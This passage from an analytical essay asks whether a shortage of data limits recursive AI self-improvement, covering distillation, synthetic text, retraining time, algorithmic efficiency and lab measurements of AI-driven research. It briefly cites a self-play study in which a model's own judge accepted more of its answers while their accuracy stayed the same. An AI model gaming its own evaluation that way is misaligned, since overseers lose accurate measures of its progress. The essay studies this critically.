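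A narrower claim is much easier to defend: a model improves when its proposals have to pass a test whose result its own beliefs don't determine, not by matching its own output. Kim and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained models on text that an earlier model of the same design had written without starting from a real document. Their earlier work had shown that this can help a single model. But averaging the predictions of many such models gave almost the same loss as averaging many ordinary ones (3.32 against 3.31), so the text seems mainly to have reduced the effect of random differences between training runs. Synthetic text based on real documents lowered the loss by at least another 0.12.

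Yang and colleagues' method fits the narrower claim too, because the real pairs of documents determined what the writing model should have produced. Their result also shows that the claim requires little, since the pairs came from text the system already had and finding them required no new human writing.

The part of Premise 2 that still holds is that a system needs evidence from outside its own output. For some purposes, that evidence can be an archive gathered once or a test that runs in seconds, so the system doesn't have to wait for more human examples. But a model can't learn what happened after its data ended by rewriting that data, nor can it learn how a new material behaves when nobody has measured it and no theory predicts it, so people or machines have to make new observations.

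## Must each new system start again from data?

The need for new observations would slow a self-improving system much less if each version could inherit what earlier versions had learned. Under Premise 3 (fresh start), every improved system has to learn its skills again from outside examples. Cegłowski thought retraining on even more data was the only way to improve a trained network, because nobody could read its weights. But when he gave his talk, researchers could already transfer skills between networks without reading their weights.

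### How one network teaches another

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, though people tend to identify it with the network's weights. Anyone who can run the network can copy that rule. In distillation, a student model acquires a teacher model's skills by training on the teacher's outputs.

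Suppose the teacher has to decide whether a photograph shows a fox, a dog or a bottle. It gives each class a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(z / T) / sum over all classes of exp(z / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones have more influence on the student. If the teacher scores a picture of a fox 6 for fox, 3 for dog and −3 for bottle, the student could learn from any of these rows:

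| Source | Fox | Dog | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| Teacher, T = 3 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |

The student looks at the same picture, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −sum over all classes of teacher's probability × log(student's probability)

with both sets of probabilities at the same temperature. Take two students that both give "fox" 50%. One gives "dog" 40% and "bottle" 10%, and the other has those two the wrong way round. Judged by the label, both have a loss of 0.69, because only the probability of the right class counts. Judged by the teacher's probabilities at T = 3, their losses are 0.81 and 1.12. The label contains only the fact that this is a fox, while the teacher's probabilities also show that it looks much more like a dog than a bottle. The teacher may have needed thousands of pictures to learn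 that.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A small network that learned from labels alone made 146 test errors. When it also had to match the probabilities of a larger network, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training pictures. After they raised its score for 3 by a fixed amount, which they chose using the test results, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could do this because the larger network's probabilities indicated which other digits looked a bit like a 3.

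### Eight hundred thousand solutions

Developers of language models often use a simpler method, in which the teacher writes answers and the student fine-tunes on them. DeepSeek prepared about 800,000 examples this way for *DeepSeek-R1*. About 600,000 were solutions to reasoning problems. A model partway through R1's training wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation.

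DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on this collection. It also took the base model behind one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
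| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The average gap is 13 points, but other developers found smaller ones. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, in which distillation scored only 1.8 points higher. According to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later reinforcement learning method brought the same Qwen model to an average of 93.6% on three mathematics tests, ahead of the R1-distilled model's 91.4%. DeepSeek's gap was therefore large partly because its own reinforcement learning was weak at that model size. Still, the distilled model learned to reason from solutions that no person had to write.

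It did not learn everything that way, because Qwen2.5-32B had already been through pretraining. In an October 2025 post, *On-Policy Distillation*, the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab describes pretraining as very difficult to distil because it involves so much information. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can beat ordinary pretraining if a teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to a certain amount of computation. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it does better to train the student normally.

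### Correcting the student's own attempts

Learning from a teacher's solutions has a weakness. They rarely contain the mistakes that the student makes, so after its first mistake the student is in a situation it never practised, and further errors follow. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the problem itself and the teacher rates every token:

signal = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

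If the student chose a token to which it gave a 60% probability and the teacher gave only 3%, the signal is −3.0, and training makes that choice less likely. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher gave it 60%, the signal is +1.1, and training makes the choice more likely. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, typically produces one score for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens.

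On-policy distillation therefore needs much less computation. Thinking Machines Lab reports figures from Qwen3's developers, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with a tenth of the computation. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) and *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026) provide two more recent comparisons. The table gives GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

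| Source of the figures | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, on Qwen3 | 17,920 | 1,800 |
| Ma | About 1,243 | About 57 |
| *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* | About 1,169 | About 47 |

In the last two rows, reinforcement learning produced the teacher, so a developer needs the resources in both columns the first time. The saving comes when another model needs the same skill. Thinking Machines Lab explains that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, which a student can skip. In one of its experiments, a student roughly matched its teacher after 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem.

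Plain fine-tuning can take even less compute. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), on-policy distillation from several teachers took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning on their written answers, not counting the compute used to write those answers.

Ma's experiment also shows that the best teacher may not be the strongest model. The student initially scored 7.10 out of 100 on 172 programming problems. A copy of the student that had already improved through reinforcement learning scored 14.65. With this copy as its teacher, the student reached 13.55 on average. Two much stronger teachers, which scored 30.42 and 34.99, lowered the student's score to below 4 and shortened its typical reasoning from almost 57,000 tokens to a few thousand. In competition mathematics, a stronger teacher raised the student's score by less than one point, while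 a later version of the student raised it by almost eight.

In both subjects, the better teacher gave a higher probability to the student's existing reasoning. Ma has not yet tested whether an unrelated teacher that gives that reasoning an equally high probability would work too. If this pattern is general, a model can easily pass its skills to a close relative but may have more trouble passing them to a successor that reasons very differently.

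### Getting past the teacher

A student that copies its teacher perfectly is only as good as the teacher. In the fox example, the loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so training stops changing the student once it matches the teacher. Ma's students finished 1.1 points below their teacher on average. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes, however, that a student sometimes does slightly better than a teacher of the same size.

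A developer can get around the limit by first improving the teacher's answers, as Hinton and colleagues did with speech recognition. One network identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly. They trained ten more of the same design, each starting from different random weights, and the average of the ten networks' predictions was right 61.1% of the time. A single student of the same size, trained on the same recordings with the averaged predictions, reached 60.8%.

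With language models, the loop would work like this:

1. The current model spends much more computation than usual on each problem, by thinking for longer or by letting many copies try it.
2. A vote or a checker selects the best answers.
3. The next model trains to give those answers straight away, and then becomes the current model.

AlphaGo Zero used this method to improve at Go, with a tree search as the first step. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests how much the first two steps can add. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt and 86.7% by majority vote over multiple attempts. If a successor could learn to score 86.7% in one attempt, a majority vote over its own attempts might raise the score again.

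As in R-Zero, though, a vote helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, three copies vote on it, and each successor learns the result of the vote perfectly. The chance of a right answer then depends on where the model started:

| Round | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
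| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

A reliable checker prevents this decline. At least one of three attempts at the harder problem is right 78% of the time. If the checker picks out the correct attempt and the successor learns from it, at least one of the successor's own three attempts is right 99% of the time. In practice the gains would be smaller, because no student learns perfectly and there are some problems that no copy can solve.

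The third step also has to let the system produce the improved answers with less computation, or each round would take more than the last. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports a promising experiment in which a student model learned a teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance, though its training included no reward for solving the tasks.

### Do the gains continue?

DeepSeek's training went through something like two rounds of the loop. The model solved 23% of hard programming problems after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, and 30% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples, which included its own correct solutions, raised this to 33%, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 34%. The later gains were smaller, but the stages had different purposes, so these results don't cleanly show the effect of repeating the loop.

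DeepSeek also tried a loop closer to AlphaGo Zero's, in which the model searched through partial answers and then trained on what it found, but the team could not get repeated gains from it. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and a network that judges unfinished answers was hard to train. The Qwen models that Yu and colleagues trained on their own labels also stopped improving after about three rounds.

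*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Most measured whether the final system was better, but only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results, so many of the reported gains could be partly luck. Twenty-six studies claimed that the system had become better at making improvements. A fair test of that claim must give the earlier and later versions the same starting system and the same budget, and only four studies did this. Chen and colleagues also cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same.

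There is therefore good evidence that gains continue for a few rounds where answers are easy to check, and for many more rounds in Go. For most other work, we don't know whether a tenth round would still help.

### Weights, data and practice tasks

Distillation is one way for a new model to inherit what an older one learned. The simplest way is to copy the older model's weights and continue training. DeepSeek started R1 from the weights of an older model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, instead of repeating pretraining. It also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, and used V3 to write some of the sample reasoning and judge some of the answers.

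Continued training can damage old skills. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on the company's internal documents, then repaired the damage by using the original model as a teacher:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

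The last model kept most of the new knowledge and recovered nearly all of its old ability to follow instructions. Developers can also train separate specialist models and combine them. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, on-policy distillation combined more than ten specialists into one model and avoided much of the performance loss that merging weights directly often causes.

Datasets, test programs and simulators are even easier to pass on, since they are ordinary files that don't depend on the network's design. A stronger successor needs harder practice tasks, but nobody has to collect ImageNet or program the rules of chess again.

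Premise 3 is therefore false for most of what a new system has to learn. Even a successor that starts from random weights can train on its predecessor's data, and its predecessor can teach it afterwards. Facts and skills that no earlier system had still need new evidence, but that is a much smaller requirement.

### The time a full retraining takes

If the improvement is a new kind of network, the old weights may be useless, and the successor would then have to train on trillions of words again. Those words are already stored, so the delay is only computing time, but it can still be long. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts a leading model's training run at about three months and estimates how much such runs would slow an intelligence explosion.

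Its simple theoretical analysis starts from a very rough estimate that software must double in quality five times before research goes twice as fast. For new generations of AI to arrive twice as fast, training runs must also take half as long. One more doubling of software quality can achieve this if developers use it to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. This works only if developers can spread the training over enough processors.

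Forethought also built a small numerical model in which AI takes over all the research before training runs have become any shorter. The table shows how many months pass in the model before capability becomes infinite. Forethought expects real progress to reach some other limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
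|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Here retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, partly because it uses half the computing power that would otherwise go to research. The theoretical estimate is much lower because it assumes training runs shrink gradually as progress speeds up, so they are already short by the time AI does all the research.

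In a rough note in which it has limited confidence, Forethought concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating. But it considers an intelligence explosion in under ten months unlikely if training runs still take three months when the explosion begins, as the longest runs do now. If runs take a month or less by then, a faster explosion becomes much more plausible.

Developers can also make many improvements without fully retraining a model, for instance by fine-tuning it, making it run faster or giving it better tools. Ord says that one round of improvement can take decades if it requires a new chip-making technology, months if it requires better pretraining, or seconds if it changes only the software around a model. But the quickest rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord expects that an AI that kept redesigning the software around itself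 without changing its weights would soon run out of useful changes.

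## Can AI find better methods instead of more data?

An AI that has run out of useful changes to the software around it would have to improve the way its successors learn. Under Premise 4 (no better method), it can't, because AI improves through more data and no system can find a learning method that removes the need for it. Several teams have tried to measure whether AI's past progress came mainly from data. Whether a system can find a better method depends on how good AI has become at AI research.

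### A 22,000-fold saving

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that by 2019, matching a 2012 network's performance on ImageNet took 44 times less computation. This figure may greatly understate the progress, because it covers only the years after a network first reached that level. Matching the 2012 network with the methods of 2005 might have taken an astronomical amount of computation, and the figure excludes the ideas that reduced that amount.

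*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares hundreds of models and estimates that better methods reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving it roughly every nine months. Developers increased the computation they used by a factor of roughly 10 million over about the same period, so better methods contributed less than added computation, though still a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on a single scale, gives estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

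The true figure could be much lower. New methods and bigger computers tend to arrive together, so researchers comparing historical models can mistake gains from size for gains from methods. One economist has argued that correcting for this would cut the estimate about tenfold. Tadepalli finds that sources' estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than their estimates of any other number in the forecast. In Tadepalli's simulations, an intelligence explosion never occurred when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, and occurred 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth.

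These numbers can also include gains from better data. Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual calculation to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. If a capability index rises 30-fold while computation rises tenfold, the remaining factor of three is attributed to better algorithms. That factor would include gains from a new network design, but also from cleaner text and better-chosen examples.

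Forethought and Epoch AI both suspect that better data accounts for much, perhaps most, of the measured gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They estimated that data selection contributed no more than threefold, but left this out of their total because the estimate was so uncertain. The two views may be compatible, since the threefold figure covers pretraining only up to 2023, and developers have since spent heavily on expert examples and practice tasks.

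The effect on Premise 4 depends on how the data got better. Software can filter spam and duplicates out of text already on disk, and an AI could write a better filter, so the hidden contribution counts against the premise if it is mostly filtering. It counts in favour if it is mostly worked examples from experts such as investment bankers, because people with that expertise have to write them.

### Less computation, more text

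All these estimates are of computation, and saving computation is different from saving data. For a standard language model, the two are related roughly by

computation = 6 × weights × tokens

A developer who reaches the same performance with 22,000 times less computation might have trained on 22,000 times fewer tokens, used a network with 22,000 times fewer parameters, or cut both by a factor of about 150.

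One of the best-known improvements made language models need more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers with more computing power to use most of it on bigger networks and relatively little on more text. In 2022, DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while its older model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better with about the same computation. Gundlach and colleagues credit this rebalancing with a 3.7-fold reduction in computation by 2023.

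The estimate for language models does allow for data separately. In simplified form, it fits every model's loss to

loss = floor + a / weights^α + b / tokens^β

A better method could lower b, so that each token teaches the model more, or raise β, so that the curve becomes steeper. Suppose β is 0.3. If a method makes each token teach as much as two did before, a developer needs half as much text for any given result, but halving the remaining error still takes ten times as much text. If the method instead raised β to 0.5, halving the remaining error would take only four times as much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found hardly any change in the exponents in the historical data. The Baidu team had found the same for its learning curves.

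This is the best evidence for Premise 4 from the history of language models. Better methods have reduced the amount of text models need by some factor, but judging from the fits, further improvement still requires as steep an increase in text as before. The evidence is limited because it comes from comparing published models that differ in many ways at once.

### One design and many adjustments

Gundlach and colleagues ran their own experiments instead. They took a small modern language model, replaced one feature at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most replacements less than doubled it. All the modern changes together, including the change of basic design, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7.

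The biggest change was from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and has to squeeze whatever it may need later into a running summary. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can look back directly at any earlier token. Its advantage grows with the amount of computation:

| Point of comparison | Extra computation the LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| Small models, easier target | 7.9 times |
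| Small models, harder target | 29 times |
| Computation typical of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Computation typical of 2023 | About 352 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million weights. If the extrapolations hold, the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing together explain 88% of the savings the team could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. In that case, a developer who kept the transformer unchanged and bought more computers would have seemed to make steady progress in methods when compared with an LSTM.

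This complicates Anthropic's claim in *When AI builds itself* that AI rarely advances by "eureka!" moments. Anthropic says that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. That probably describes how researchers spend their days. But if one design accounts for most of the gain in efficiency, an AI that is excellent at fixing what breaks could still miss most of that gain.

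The rebalancing is a more encouraging example, because it came from training many models of different sizes and fitting curves to the results, which an AI could do. But an AI that screens ideas on small models might also throw away a design whose advantage appears only at large scale. The transformer would have passed such a screen, because it was already ahead on the smallest models.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large scales because the computing power available to them was growing rapidly. If it had stayed fixed, they might have looked for different methods. The same could apply to data. As long as more text was easy to download, developers had little reason to look for methods that didn't need it.

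### Three agents for every researcher

AI companies have published several measurements of how much of their research AI now does, but most of them count activity rather than results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of work by a coding agent, whether or not the work is useful. The ratio was below one until June.

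Researchers at OpenAI were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company also had far more computing power by then, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People still had to steer them on longer jobs, intervening at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

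Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work at a high level. This measure is more informative than a count of hours because leading a project includes deciding how to do it. However, 26% of the work could produce much more or much less than 26% of the progress.

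Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company itself thinks this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a way to estimate by how much:

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Uplift is how many times more research a person gets done. β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. σ (sigma) measures how easily extra code can stand in for other work, such as interpreting results. Nobody observes g directly, but it is possible to work backwards from the eightfold rise in code. For values of σ from 0.5 to 2, the model gives:

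| Share of time once spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| 75% | 4.8 to 5.0 |

So the answer depends mainly on how much of the job was coding before. Someone who used to code for half the day and now produces eight times as much code gets less than three times as much done, even if the extra code is as useful as the old code.

### Fifty-two times faster

Other measurements test how well AI does a set task. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

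Comparing the models is informative because they all start from the same program. The figure of 52 means little by itself, since it depends on how slow that program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The effect on a real system can be small. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made one calculation in the training of the company's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%.

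A more open-ended project asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model trains on answers from the weak one, many of them wrong, and the aim is for it to do nearly as well as if it had trained on correct answers. The score is

gap recovered = (result − weak model's score) / (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one scores 80% when trained on correct answers, a result of 70% recovers half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would be a score of 64.6% in this example. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% of it, which would be a score of 79.4%. The agents proposed the ideas, designed every experiment and shared their findings.

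They also had more time, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. More seriously, the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Human researchers also often develop methods that work only on the models they were developed on, but this kind of failure would keep a successor from benefiting.

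Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

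All the models faced the same cases, so the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that AI is getting better at the part of research that people thought would be hardest to automate, though it started from a low level. The 64% alone does not show that the model has better judgement than a researcher, because the researcher had made a poor choice in all these cases. In 127 other cases where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

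### An education in research

None of these tasks came with a set of worked solutions. Claude had no collection of faster versions of Anthropic's training program to imitate, and there were no finished projects on weak supervision from which to copy the winning method. The models had already learned programming, statistics and machine learning, mostly from human writing. They applied those skills to a new problem and learned the rest by running experiments.

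The data argument assumes that a system must learn every improvement from examples of that improvement. In AI research, the large dataset is used to train the researcher, and each discovery then takes a few hundred experiments. Human researchers work in roughly the same way. They need about twenty years of education, but they don't need another twenty for each discovery.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI research suits this approach better than most fields, because agents can quickly test changes and find out which ones speed up their own progress. They cite an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. An education in research evidently doesn't cover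 every skill, and the missing ones may well need more data of their own.

### Is progress itself faster?

A company with busy, skilful agents may still progress no faster if something else holds it up. At Anthropic, people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. In another note, METR (2026) separates evidence about what goes into research from evidence about how fast capabilities improve. It warns that reports of AI's contributions favour successes. Measures of capability avoid this problem but are only available later, because the improvement has to show up in a finished model. To work out how much of the improvement came from AI, researchers also have to subtract what people and extra computing power contributed.

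In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company considers somewhat too high. Anthropic had said that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which considers what a true fourfold gain would imply, calls this far too pessimistic. Redwood Research guesses that progress doubles once researchers work about five times as fast, and it understands the threshold in another forecasting group's model to be around eight. Nobody has measured how researchers' productivity affects overall progress, so the same survey answer could mean that progress has almost doubled or that it has barely changed.

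In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR then spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR believed that much of the increase was due to AI.

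These two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be at the same moment without AI, while METR compared it with the previous year, when the company also had less computing power. METR's estimate is the closest to a direct measurement of faster progress, and it comes from outside the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR weighed it.

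The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI. The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. This also bears on Premise 4, because progress sped up with a new method that relies less on human-written answers. Developers also spent much more on computing in those years, so the new method can't account for all of the speedup.

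Pretraining loss may become another public measure of progress. OpenAI published the history of its models' loss in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time at both companies. But it measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. We also can't tell from a lower loss whether the improvement came from more text, more computation or a better method.

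Even if METR is right, progress at twice the old pace fits a year's work into six months, which is still far short of fitting years of work into months.

### A better improver, or a luckier one

Self-improvement is recursive only if the improved AI is also better at making the next improvement. Chen and colleagues audited 90 self-improvement studies and explain how easily a study can appear to show this when nothing has improved.

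Suppose a system proposes 99 changes to itself, none of which affects its performance, and keeps a change whenever its test score beats the best so far. Scores vary a little by chance, so some changes will look like improvements. On average, the system will accept 4.2 of them, and its final score will be about 2.5 standard deviations higher than its first. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, the system will appear to have gained 2.5 points.

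Testing the final system on fresh tasks would expose this, but only 60% of the studies clearly did so. The true share may be lower. Chen and colleagues used an AI assistant for much of the reading, and in a random sample that people checked, the share was 45%. Only 37% of the studies compared their system with an alternative that had the same budget. Without that comparison, a loop may look impressive only because it made more attempts.

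One improver can also look better than another just because it worked on a system that was easier to improve. Suppose two systems have the same score, but only one has an easy improvement left. Any improver might raise that system's score by 8 points and the other's by 1. If an early improver works on the harder system and a later improver works on the easier one, the later improver will look eight times better, even though the two are equally good.

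Only four of the studies that claimed a better improver ruled this out. They gave the original and updated improvers identical copies of one system and equal budgets, and three of the four found a clear gain. In one of those three, the original improver added 4.9 points to its copy, and the updated improver added 7.2. These results are evidence that a system can get better at improving systems, at least for one step. They don't show that the gain would grow with repetition, which would require running the same test over many generations. Most of the 90 studies also worked in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the results.

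### Methods that need less data

People have already found methods that greatly reduce the data a program needs. EfficientZero, for example, needed 500 times less play than DeepMind's first Atari program. The remaining question is whether an AI can find such a method.

Of the projects above, weak supervision comes closest to replacing data with a better method. Developers often have to buy correct answers from people, and the agents found a way to get most of the benefit of those answers from a weaker model's flawed ones. If the method had worked on larger models, it would have been a clear example of an AI reducing the need for human data, though it would not have reduced the amount of text used in pretraining. The training-speed task doesn't reduce that amount either, since a faster program processes the same text in less time. None of the company measurements described here shows how much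 less data a model needs because of a method an AI found.

The saving would also have to be large and repeated in each generation. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. If each new generation needed four times as much text as the last with unchanged methods, and no more text were available, better methods would have to make each token four times as useful every generation. Kim and colleagues' best rewriting method, which people designed, made each real token as useful as 1.8 tokens, which is less than half of one fourfold gain on a logarithmic scale.

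Not all of that has to come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning with computed rewards, longer thinking and distillation all improve a model without more human text, and an AI can work on any of them. Premise 4 holds only if every such method fails, which is hard to believe given the evidence that AI can now do a growing share of the kind of research that produced them. Slow progress on sample efficiency itself is much more plausible, because decades of human work on language models have left the exponents about where they were.

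A developer could test this directly by training models on the same text with an old method and with one that an AI had found, then measuring how much more text the old method needs to catch up. The developer would have to repeat the test at several model sizes, since the gap between the LSTM and the transformer looks far smaller in small models than in large ones.
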